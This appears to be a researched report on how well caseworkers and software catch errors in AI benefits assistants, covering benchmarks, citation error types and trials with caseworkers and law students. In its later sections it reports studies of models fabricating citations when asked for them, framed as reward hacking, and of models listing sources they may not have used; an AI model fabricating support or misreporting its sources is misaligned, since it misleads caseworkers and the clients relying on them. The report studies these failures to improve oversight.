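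People become more complacent as the machine improves. In an experiment in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for target letters in images on which a mock AI had drawn boxes. The more accurate the boxes were, the more likely participants were to accept a box around the wrong letter. Their overall accuracy still rose, because there were fewer wrong boxes to accept. An office shouldn't choose a worse assistant to keep its staff alert unless the gain in d is large enough to make up for the extra errors, and in this experiment it wasn't.

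In a working paper, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a similar loss of effort among recruiters. According to Collins in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse AI stayed more critical and improved their own skills.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows why this can happen even among rational workers. Its model is close to the formula above, except that checkers never change a right answer to a wrong one. Workers would rather avoid effort and the employer can't observe it, so the employer pays for accurate results. But if the AI is nearly always right, a worker who does nothing gets nearly the same results as one who checks everything. For a worker who is indifferent to risk and whose pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the minimum payment needed to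 sustain a given effort is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate. Moving from the 15% assistant to the 3% one would multiply that minimum by five. More elaborate payment rules that depend only on accuracy slow the increase but can't stop it.

Most caseworkers earn a salary rather than a payment per correct answer, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The underlying problem still applies, because a supervisor who looks only at final accuracy will have trouble telling caseworkers who check carefully from those who don't check.

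Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) rejected the related idea of making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. For benefits offices, Yin and colleagues have the better argument, provided that the planted errors are few and someone removes them before they reach a client, because staff who know about the test can still trust the assistant's ordinary output.

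Bainbridge's broader argument is harder to answer. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch for failures. Psychologists already knew that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep paying close attention to a display on which little happens. Managers often required operators to keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A caseworker could record section numbers in the same way. The job was also contradictory, because the company had installed the computer because it performed better than the operator, and then asked the operator to judge whether it was performing well.

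Part of this argument doesn't apply to caseworkers, because Bainbridge's operators had to follow a fast-moving process in real time, while a cited answer stays on the screen and the caseworker has to act on each one. But her point about skill applies well. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and they develop it by using it and seeing the results. She worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An eligibility worker who has looked up the medical deduction a hundred times knows that it depends on age or disability, and will notice when an answer leaves that out. A new colleague who has always asked the assistant may not notice. An office could therefore measure a good detection rate in the year it adopts an assistant and have a much lower one five years later.

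### Seeing the answer first

In a citation check, the caseworker normally reads the AI's answer before the source. This can create an anchoring effect, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. A caseworker who has just read that mileage is deductible will probably look in the manual for the word "mileage", find it, and stop. One who starts by asking what this client can deduct is more likely to begin at the top of the section, where the age condition is.

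*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* also found that performance fell steeply when an AI wrongly predicted whether two faces matched. It cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer.

However, deciding first means doing the research the assistant was supposed to save. Suppose this takes ten minutes and raises d to 0.9, with f still at 0.02. The 15% assistant's error rate would fall to 3.2% instead of 7.7%, but each net error avoided would take 85 minutes instead of 27. That might be reasonable for an eligibility worker with a difficult claim, but hardly for a helper on the phone.

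### When checking is easier than answering

The best argument for citation checks is that confirming an answer can be much quicker than finding it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a maze. Finding a path through it may take a long time, but if an AI draws one, anyone can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. People can then accept the right answers quickly and spend their effort on the wrong ones, so the person and the AI together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

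Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from studies in which an AI advised people and explained its advice. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, the team outperformed both the person and the AI. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but it did as well without the explanation. Most of the failures involved explanations of how the AI had reached its answer, such as which words had influenced it. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the results, so it is weaker evidence that their theory would predict new results than that it fits past ones. They think few kinds of explanation allow verification, but they include a passage quoted from a trusted source in reply to a factual question.

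That is a fair description of what Nava's assistant provides. Lijo's model also supports it. In that model, a better AI makes a well-informed worker faster but no more accurate, because the worker checks less. This holds until the AI is so good that checking isn't worthwhile. Making each check easier, however, reduces the number of errors that get through. On this view, an agency would gain more accuracy from better quotations than from a somewhat better language model, but Lijo has not tested this prediction on people.

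How much a citation check should help depends on the question. If a caseworker asks for the federal threshold for medical expenses, a quotation containing the $35 figure is almost enough to confirm the answer. If the caseworker asks what this client can deduct, a quotation can show that a rule exists, but it can't show whether another rule changes the result. Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes, where showing that one path hits a wall doesn't show that there is no other way out. To confirm $12.13 for the Georgia driver, a caseworker has to rule out any state exception, which can take about as long as answering the question from scratch.

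Making checks faster doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the checked answers as a random selection, but caseworkers choose what to check. If they can pick out the answers most likely to be wrong, partial checking works much better than the worked example suggests. Suppose they check a fifth of the answers from the assistant with a 15% error rate, and that fifth contains half of its errors. The final error rate is then about 10.8% instead of 13.5%, for the same amount of work. This requires some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better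 AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarizes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. An agency might find, for example, that its assistant is reliable on federal thresholds and poor on state exceptions, and require checks only for the exceptions.

An office also doesn't know e for its own questions and would have to check answers carefully to estimate it. To be 95% confident that an assistant's error rate is below the 3.2% break-even point, the office would need to check about 92 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time would pass that test only about one time in six, so in practice the office would need a larger sample.

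More importantly, the formula weights all errors equally. With the 3% assistant, checkers corrected 18 answers in 1,000 and spoiled 19. If the errors they corrected would have cost clients twice as much as the ones they introduced, the check did more good than harm even though it raised the error rate. With the 5% assistant, full checking corrects 30 answers and spoils 19, so the error rate falls. But clients could still be worse off if the spoiled answers mostly take a deduction away from people like the 63-year-old driver and the corrected ones mostly remove small overpayments. The state's payment error rate would not show whether they were, because it counts a dollar underpaid the same as a dollar overpaid. Before an agency can judge whether its checks are worthwhile, it has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters, and to whom.

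## Audits of AI answers: which errors a citation check can expose

An agency that wants to estimate *e* for its own assistant can start with published tests, but most count something other than wrong answers. The tests also show what kinds of mistakes AI models make. A caseworker who opens the cited page will catch some of these almost every time and others almost never.

### Scores on SNAP questions

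Vals AI's Public Benefits Bench has 459 questions covering all 50 states, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. The published scores come from a random 230 of them. Each question starts with a short query, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP eligibility in Indiana. A second AI model plays the client and supplies facts during the conversation, such as the size of the bonus. A third model grades the answers against about seven criteria per question, which SNAP policy experts validated.

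A model's score is the share of these criteria that it meets. On October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90% and Wonder Full with 73.75%. For a question about how long unused benefits stay on a Missouri client's card, the expected answer includes a warning that large balances risk theft. An answer without the warning is incomplete but could still be correct, so the top score does not mean that 23% of the answers were wrong. An answer could also meet six of its seven criteria and fail the one that decides the case. If a model met each criterion 77% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all seven on only about one question in six. Failures probably cluster in practice, so the true share is likely to be higher.

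The AI grading is also imperfect. Experts graded 124 of the same criteria, and the AI grader's marks matched theirs on 80.6%. The AI grader failed 15 criteria that the experts passed and passed 7 that the experts failed, so the published scores may be several points too low.

Claude Opus 5 spent about 30 minutes on each question, counting all its turns and searches. No model that took less than two minutes scored above 52%, and two minutes is about as long as one of Nava's helpers could leave a client on hold. An assistant that searches a small set of documents could be faster than one that searches the web, but an agency shouldn't assume that a tool used during phone calls will score as well as the top models on the leaderboard.

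In June, Vals AI published a comparison of twelve models with and without web search, and with and without a conversation.

| | Single reply | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 28.2% | 52.7% |
| Web search | 32.7% | 58.4% |

Access to sources helped much less than conversation, and it lowered the scores of two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. Models that searched more did not always score higher. Kimi K2.6 averaged 58 searches per question and scored 56.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 19 and scored 68.1%.

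These results suggest that models lose more accuracy when they don't know the client's circumstances than when they can't look up the policy. If so, a check that only compares the answer with the policy will miss a large share of the errors. The results probably exaggerate the difference, though, because a conversation also gives the model more chances to meet the criteria. In the Missouri example, the simulated client replied to the first answer with five more sets of questions, one of which asked whether the model was sure which rule Missouri used.

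Vals AI did not test models that answer from a fixed set of official documents, as Nava's assistant does, but legal research offers some evidence about similar tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation of commercial legal tools that used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Vendors marketed some of them as free of hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. The tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models. Retrieval therefore seems to prevent many errors, but it still leaves many for a person to find.

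### Citations in government chat logs

*GovChat* examines what officials actually typed to chatbots, whereas benchmarks use questions that researchers wrote or selected. Its researchers used public records requests to collect 3,216 chat threads dating from 2023 to 2026 from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. About a fifth of the threads involved policy analysis. The researchers found that 19% of the chatbots' legal citations were erroneous.

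The abstract doesn't define an erroneous citation. It lists misstatements of law as a separate risk, which suggests that the 19% refers to the citations themselves, but the errors could still range from a wrong section number to a real statute that has nothing to do with the question. A caseworker would notice a wrong section number as soon as the page failed to open, but would have to read the statute to find that it was irrelevant.

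The figure shows that bad citations reach public employees in their ordinary work. It is not an error rate for benefits assistants, because the logs cover many kinds of government work and go back to much older models. It also measures the accuracy of citations, not answers. A chatbot can give the right income limit with the wrong section number, or the wrong limit with a correct citation.

### Six kinds of error

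The table below sorts errors by what a caseworker would see on opening the cited page. The answer about Guardian's Allowance, a UK benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died, came from a real AI model. The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, found it when it compared AI models' answers to more than 22,000 synthetic questions with the official guidance on gov.uk. The link in that example is hypothetical, as are the other five examples.

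| Error | Benefits example | Would opening the cited page reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The assistant cites a section of Georgia's manual that does not exist. | Yes, if the caseworker can search the whole manual. |
| Real source that does not support the answer | The assistant links to the official page on Guardian's Allowance but tells a carer that only the guardian of a child who has died can claim it. | Yes, if the caseworker reads the conditions. |
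| Misquotation | The assistant quotes Louisiana's rule on transportation costs without the word "verified". | Only if the caseworker compares the wording closely. |
| Superseded rule | The assistant quotes the federal text that still listed internet fees as a shelter cost a year after Congress barred them. | Usually not, because the page is official and the quotation is exact. |
| Omitted exception | The assistant gives the 63-year-old Georgia driver $12.13 under the federal formula and leaves out the state's flat $161. | Not if the exception is in another document. |
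| Right rule applied to the wrong facts | The assistant allows mileage for a 63-year-old in Georgia who borrows a neighbor's car. | Only if the caseworker knows whose car it is. |

Invented sources may be a small part of the problem, although they get the most attention, partly because of court cases. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and classified 5,140 of their citations. It found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real law that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a law that did not exist. A lawyer who confirmed only that each law existed would have caught about 3% of the bad citations.

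An AI grader did the classifying, but a three-person legal team checked a subset of the answers and agreed with its flags in 91% of cases. The proportions will differ for other models and other bodies of law; GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, while the weakest model got 23.1%. Even so, the result is a good reason not to let staff treat a working link as a completed check.

Newer models don't necessarily invent fewer sources. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The share of citations that were invented, or that attached the wrong case name to a real reference, fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The models drafted court documents from memory, so an agency can learn little from these results about an assistant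 whose software builds the links. That design rules out invented sources and misquotations but can't prevent the other four errors in the table.

### An accurate page and a wrong answer

Omitted exceptions are hard to catch because every part of the citation can be correct. The Missouri question is an example. Federal rules let each state choose whether to remove unused SNAP benefits from a client's card after 274 days without account activity or 274 days after issuing the benefits, even if the client has used the card since. Missouri uses the issue date, so a client there who makes occasional small purchases to keep the account active would still lose the older benefits.

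In Vals AI's sample conversation, the model cited the federal regulation, explained both options and said it could not confirm which one Missouri used. It advised the client to plan for the stricter one. A model could do little better without the state's own policy. A less careful assistant might have mentioned only the activity rule, and a caseworker who checked the citation would have found that rule in the regulation.

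An attentive reader of the regulation should at least see that states have a choice and find out what Missouri chose. In other cases the exception may be on the cited page. The Open Data Institute found that one model's answer to a pregnant woman wrongly described the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. An official page about who can claim the grant would probably exclude Scotland, so reading it would be enough to catch the error. An agency could make omitted exceptions easier to catch by putting its state options next to the federal rules they modify.

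In older tests, chatbots often gave incomplete answers. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* scored chatbots' answers about SNAP and Medicaid in 2024. On questions about a particular household, such as one with foster children, the answers scored 100% for relevance but only 54% for completeness. When asked for all of a program's eligibility criteria at once, the chatbots scored 90% for relevance and 40% for completeness. The two graders were not experts in state policy and the models are now obsolete, so the scores are weak evidence about current tools. The pattern is still worrying for citation checks because an answer that stays on topic but leaves out a condition gives the reader no obvious reason to doubt it.

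The Open Data Institute found that models became less accurate when researchers made their answers more concise. A helper with a client on the phone needs a short answer, which leaves less room for conditions and exceptions.

Models can also apply exceptions badly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested eight models on eligibility rules in which one exception may depend on another. On the English-language requirement for UK citizenship, which people can meet in several ways, all the leading models tested scored 100%, while the cheaper GPT-5-nano scored 48.8%. That requirement is only one part of the citizenship rules, and the paper reports that even leading models fail on some longer chains of exceptions. An agency that chooses a smaller model to save money should therefore test it on exceptions rather than rely on its average score.

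A citation check may not expose errors caused by missing facts about the user's circumstances, because no policy document contains those facts. The Open Data Institute describes a model that gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without first obtaining its legal form, which determines which return is due and when. Checking an official page would have confirmed that the deadline was real without exposing this omission.

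A caseworker can catch this kind of error only by reading the rule for its conditions and asking the client about each one, which is closer to interviewing than to checking a citation. An eligibility worker who has already interviewed the client may have the facts on file, while a helper might have heard only the client's question.

### Supporting an answer and producing it

A citation supports an answer if the cited passage, read correctly, shows that the answer is right, even if the model didn't get the answer from that passage. A model may have learned the $35 medical expense threshold in training, answered from memory, and then selected a paragraph with the same figure. The caseworker would see a correct answer with a good citation either way.

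A caseworker checking a single answer needs to know whether the cited passage supports it. Whether the assistant used the manual or answered from memory becomes important when a rule changes. If Georgia raised its flat deduction from $161 to $170 and updated the manual, an assistant that reads the manual would give the new figure, but one that answers from memory might still give $161. If it showed the updated paragraph alongside that answer, a careful caseworker would notice the mismatch. If it showed a paragraph that explains who qualifies but doesn't mention the amount, the caseworker would have no figure to compare with the answer.

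An agency can test whether an assistant's answer depends on the passage it cites without knowing how the model works internally. It could change the figure in a private copy of the manual, say from $161 to $170, or remove the passage, then ask the same question again. If the assistant still answers $161 with the same confidence, it did not need the passage, even if the original passage supports that figure.

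Nava's method has the model list the paragraphs it used, but the model generates that list too, so these may not be the paragraphs it actually used. A paragraph the model selects to match its answer is likely to agree with that answer, so it is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than a paragraph the caseworker found independently.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) provides direct evidence that asking models for citations leads them to produce citations even when they have no source. The study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to models that anyone can download. Among models further trained to follow instructions and give preferred answers, asking for citations raised the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer raised it much less. These models had no documents to search and were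 smaller than the leading commercial ones. For similar models, an instruction to "always cite the policy" could make answers look better supported while making their citations less reliable.

### Whether software can do the check

If software could check citations, caseworkers could use their two minutes to consider the client's circumstances. The simplest such software looks up each citation in a database. Naboulsi's lookup tool searched several databases of research papers and court decisions, but its results matched human labels for only 46% of a 50-citation sample. Since 88% of those citations were real, a program that labeled every citation real would have done far better. The tool could not distinguish a source that didn't exist from one its databases didn't cover, or check whether a real source supported the claim.

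Naboulsi then added an AI judge that could search the web and read pages. Agreement rose to 96%, but the sample had so few fabrications that the advantage over calling every citation real could have been chance. A second sample of 150 citations was a better test because it had more fabrications. On that sample, the combined system was right 71.9% of the time after weighting, compared with 54.6% for calling every citation real, and it caught 78% of the fabrications. Naboulsi labeled both samples alone, so we don't know how often a second person would have disagreed.

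The 46% figure shows the risk of checking citations against a database with gaps, but lookup need not fail in a benefits office. An agency has a complete list of its own manual sections, so software can easily tell whether section 3616 exists. The more relevant weakness is that Naboulsi's AI judge never flagged a real source cited for the wrong claim, the error that made up most of the bad citations in the Colombian test. The judge's standards also shifted partway through the work. The share of citations it labeled fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of material had barely changed. An agency that used such a judge would need to retest it regularly with deliberately planted errors.

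Liu and colleagues tested software on a wider range of errors. They collected 1,300 legal excerpts. Of these, 1,000 came from appeal briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022, and the researchers inserted errors into half of these 1,000. The other 300 were AI-written summaries of what a court had decided, most of them wrong. AI agents could search the web and a free database of court opinions, and read the opinions they found. The table gives the share of errors that two of these agents detected in the 390 excerpts set aside for testing.

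| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name and reference do not match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |

Access to sources made a large difference. Without search tools, GPT-5 detected 58.2% of the errors. Results on page numbers were poor partly because many free copies of court opinions lack the official page numbers. GPT-5 ran out of its 30 permitted steps on almost 30% of the excerpts, so allowing more steps would probably have raised its detection rate.

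GPT-5's thoroughness also led to false alarms. About 59% of the passages it flagged contained no inserted error, compared with 24% for Claude Code. Some false alarms occurred because the database was incomplete. Of 132 correct citations missing from the database, GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter and Gemini 2.5 Flash two-thirds.

False alarms would be a bigger problem with an assistant that made fewer citation errors. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error. If only one in twenty did, and Claude Code wrongly flagged correct citations at the same rate, roughly two-thirds of its flags would be false. Staff would lose time investigating these, or override correct answers if they acted on the flags without investigating.

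The benchmark shows that software can catch most invented sources and many unsupported claims, at least in short excerpts with deliberate errors. It doesn't show how well software would check benefits manuals, which are organized differently from court opinions. The inserted misquotations were also milder than the ones a benefits office should worry about. Liu and colleagues replaced a word or two with synonyms that kept the meaning, whereas dropping "verified" from Louisiana's rule could lead a helper to tell a client that no proof is necessary.

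A more serious limitation is that all five error types concern the match between a citation and its source. An AI agent that detected all five would still approve $12.13 for the Georgia driver, unless it also searched for rules that the answer doesn't cite. An agency could ask an agent to look for state exceptions to each answer, but it would need to measure separately how well the agent finds them.

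Another approach is to write the eligibility rules as a computer program that works out the answer from the client's facts. In *Confidently Wrong*, the developers of one such program compare it with language models. Such a program can't omit an exception that somebody has encoded, and it can require a caseworker to enter the client's age and say who owns the car. But people have to encode every state option correctly and update the program when the law changes. Digital Government Hub found that language models could help translate policy into code but needed human oversight where the policy logic was complex. The program would also be limited to written policy, and Vals AI's experts found that language models often failed on questions that depended on local office procedures, which federal manuals and state websites don't describe.

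## Trials with caseworkers, adjudicators and officials

Audits identify an assistant's errors but don't measure how many of them a caseworker would catch. The most direct evidence on this comes from a randomized experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, who tested 125 caseworkers between May and July 2025. The researchers showed the caseworkers no citations and asked them not to use Google, chatbots or other outside tools. The experiment therefore measures how well people catch AI errors using only memory and judgment, the baseline that a citation check has to improve on.

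### Caseworkers and a chatbot of known quality

The caseworkers were helpers at Los Angeles nonprofits, with about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. The researchers used GPT-4 to write scenarios based on mistakes that are common in federal quality control data, then had professional SNAP auditors revise the questions and confirm the answers. The questions were deliberately hard, since they covered mistakes made by eligibility workers, who have more SNAP training than helpers do.

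A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only each question and a card describing the client. The other 94 also saw a suggestion that appeared gradually on the screen, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had collected the suggestions from OpenAI models in advance, choosing the most helpful right answer to each question and, where they had one, the most plausible wrong answer. This let them set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot, from 53% (21 of the 45 questions wrong) to 100%.

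In the table, the chatbot averages weight each version by the number of caseworkers who saw it.

| Chatbot shown | Caseworkers | Chatbot's average accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| 53–73% accurate | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| 80–93% accurate | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| 96–100% accurate | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 27 points higher than the control group, but all three groups with a chatbot scored lower than they would have by accepting every suggestion. The gap grew from 6 points with the worst chatbots to about 22 with the best. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", because caseworkers' accuracy levels off while the chatbot's keeps rising. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was right every time scored only 65%, compared with 22% for the control group.

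### What a wrong suggestion does

To compare correct and incorrect suggestions fairly, the analysis covered only the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with an incorrect one. The control group answered 38% of these correctly. Accuracy rose to 73% with a correct suggestion and fell to 18.5% with an incorrect one, so incorrect suggestions misled roughly half of the people who would have answered correctly on their own.

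Knowing the subject gave little protection against wrong suggestions. On the easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of this drop is uncertain.

The trial included the medical travel question, one of four whose answer depended on the client's circumstances. Some caseworkers saw a client who was at least 60 or had a disability, and others saw an adult under 60 without a disability. On these four questions, the control group scored 33%, caseworkers with a right suggestion scored 68%, and those with a wrong one scored 7%. The 7% figure comes from at most 74 answers, but it is worrying because checking the cited page often wouldn't reveal this kind of error either.

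Caseworkers also couldn't tell how good their chatbot was. The accuracy they perceived had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They agreed with good and bad chatbots at similar rates, and the best predictor of whether someone would accept the next suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones. People who thought highly of the chatbot scored better, but only because they followed it more often, which usually improved their scores.

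Carelessness doesn't explain much of this. About 37% of participants failed a difficult attention check halfway through. Among those who passed, accuracy was 73% when the suggestion was correct and 21% when it was wrong, almost the same as for all participants.

### Why an 85% chatbot can produce 65% accuracy

Nava's real chatbot answered 85% of the trial's multiple-choice questions correctly. Suppose caseworkers used a chatbot of that quality and responded to right and wrong suggestions at the rates above. Of 1,000 suggestions, 850 would be right. The caseworkers would keep about 620 of these and replace 230 with wrong answers. They would correct 28 of the 150 wrong suggestions. About 65% of their final answers would be right, compared with 85% if they followed every suggestion.

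With these rates, the formula for checking gives a break-even AI error rate of 59%. If the chatbot is wrong less often than that, these caseworkers' judgment lowers accuracy compared with accepting all its answers. The chatbot still helps them, since the control group got only 38% of the same questions right.

The 65% is a rough estimate. The 35 questions were harder than the test as a whole, and the 17 caseworkers with chatbots of about this quality scored 73% overall. The 73% is probably a better guide to their general accuracy, though it is still more than 13 points below the chatbot's. The estimate also assumes that people respond to suggestions in the same way however good the chatbot is. The similar agreement rates support this assumption, but the groups were small. The researchers also deliberately picked plausible wrong answers, so caseworkers might catch more of an assistant's ordinary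 mistakes.

The estimate also looks too optimistic because real clients don't ask multiple-choice questions. Nava's chatbot scored only 76% on open-ended versions of the same questions, and repeating the calculation with that figure gives 60%.

Most of the errors in the 85% example come from caseworkers rejecting correct suggestions. Halving these false overrides would raise final accuracy from 65% to about 76%, while tripling the rate at which caseworkers catch wrong suggestions would raise it only to about 70%. Citations might therefore help more by persuading caseworkers to accept correct answers than by exposing wrong ones, provided caseworkers read the source. Citations that made every answer look more trustworthy would also raise average accuracy with a good chatbot, but caseworkers would then catch almost none of the remaining mistakes.

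Telling staff to be more suspicious would not solve this. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, participants were less likely to agree with the chatbot's answer when they thought the question was too difficult for it. Their doubts helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones. Some participants searched the web for every question and trusted the results over the chatbot, which the researchers also count as underreliance.

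A citation check should in principle help with both problems, because it lets caseworkers judge a suggestion by more than their general trust in the AI. Gosciak and colleagues suggest verbatim policy quotations for this reason, but they warn that the benefit depends on time and motivation. In their trial, the median question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, far less than it takes to read a manual section. Checking manuals would also be a new habit for many participants, since 43% said they used policy manuals once a month or less. In March 2026, the researchers wrote that they were exploring whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy, but they do not appear to have published the results yet.

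### Reviewers who could see the evidence

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues did give people citations in a study of court work, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*. If someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the court can enter a default judgment, which lets the creditor collect without a trial. California law requires certain evidence first, and court staff have only minutes to look for it in each case. The researchers audited 100 default judgments that one California court had granted and found that 37 cases had errors the creditor should have corrected first, and that four had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

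Their AI assistant searches the case file, which averages about 55 pages, and recommends whether to count each of seven requirements as met. The language model first picks out relevant quotations. Software then searches for each one in the file, replaces it with the exact original wording, and discards any it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation using the quotations that remain. A reviewer can open the original page with the quoted words highlighted.

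The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes with a research attorney from the court, and randomly gave some of them the assistant. All the students had the full files, a checklist of requirements and up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster.

The next table gives the accuracy of the students alone, the assistant alone, and the two together. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how many real defects the students caught without the assistant and with it.

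| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit for suing | 78% | 86% | 88% | 32, then 34 of 35 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% | 14, then 13 of 17 |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 89% | 91% | 18, then 16 of 24 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% | 5, then 5 of 9 |
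| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 1, then 1 of 1 |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 98% | 99% | No defects |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% | 11, then 18 of 19 |

Averaged over the seven requirements, the law students with the assistant were about half a point more accurate than the assistant alone. The margin is small, but the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study did much worse than their chatbots. The students evidently kept most of the AI's right answers and corrected some of its wrong ones.

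The students improved with the assistant mainly because they rejected less valid evidence. These false alarms fell from roughly 150 to 85, which accounts for more than nine-tenths of the improvement. Across all seven requirements, the students caught 81 of 105 defects without the assistant and 87 with it. Seeing the relevant quotation seems to have stopped many students from rejecting evidence that was there all along.

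Students with the assistant caught fewer defects involving the written-off balance and the debtor's address, but the differences, one case and two cases, are too small to distinguish from chance. Overreliance could produce this pattern if students accepted the assistant's recommendations to approve defective cases.

The study doesn't establish that the citations caused the improvement, because no group received the same recommendations without quotations and no one had to open a source. Checking is also relatively easy in this setting. The answers to most of the questions are in the file, so a reviewer who sees the right page can usually answer them. By contrast, a caseworker reading Georgia's transportation chart has to know that an age condition appears elsewhere.

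Court staff might also respond differently because the court rarely rejected requests, whereas the students tended to reject too many. In a random sample of 100 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the study covered, although the researchers found serious defects in six. An assistant that makes suspicious reviewers less suspicious could be less useful, or even harmful, for staff who already approve nearly everything. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, where staff may have only four minutes per case.

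### Adjudicators in Colorado

The trial closest to an eligibility worker's job took place in Colorado's unemployment insurance program. Adjudicators there decide whether someone who has left a job qualifies for benefits, and they often have to send the worker or the employer further questions first. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tool that suggests topics to follow up and drafts the questions. The tool doesn't answer questions about policy or cite policy.

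Eight adjudicators worked on 200 historical claims in which the worker had quit. They switched each week between using the tool and working without it, and produced 788 drafts. Members of the state's quality assurance team then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing how the adjudicators had produced them.

All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, six said they would use it regularly, and half believed it saved time in preparing questions. But it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, a difference well within what chance could produce, and the reviewers did not prefer the drafts written with it. An agency that relied on a staff survey could easily have concluded that the tool worked.

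On complicated claims, the adjudicators spent as much time checking and editing the AI's draft as it had saved them. They used the draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded almost all of it 1% of the time. Reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the AI's originals, but the edited drafts were no better than the ones the same adjudicators wrote alone.

Magesh and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of overreliance or underreliance. This fairly describes how people edited, but it is weaker evidence about errors, because a set of follow-up questions has no single right answer and the researchers planted no mistakes to test whether anyone would remove them. An adjudicator could rewrite half of a draft and still leave out the question whose answer would have decided the claim.

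The tool may have helped some people more than others. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their drafts had been worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but the difference disappeared when they used it. Two people are too few to generalize from, but an agency testing a citation check should report results for individual workers as well as the average.

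Work done in a trial can be better than everyday work, which is a problem for all research of this kind. Reviewers preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the ones Colorado had actually sent on the same claims, by 56% to 26%. The volunteers may have been unusually skilled, they had no backlog, and they knew they were being studied. Caseworkers in a trial of citation checks would probably also check more carefully than usual, so the trial would probably overstate the share of errors they catch in everyday work.

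### A pilot with real clients

According to Chen and colleagues, Nava piloted its chatbot for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County while they were serving clients. The chatbot's answers came with citations, unlike the suggestions in the trial.

About 65% of the caseworkers with access to the chatbot used it, and they sent an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time. In a survey question about recommending the chatbot to colleagues, 40% were enthusiastic and others much less so. The pilot also suggested that the chatbot made learning the rules less stressful, but the results were inconclusive because the sample was small and fewer people answered the final survey.

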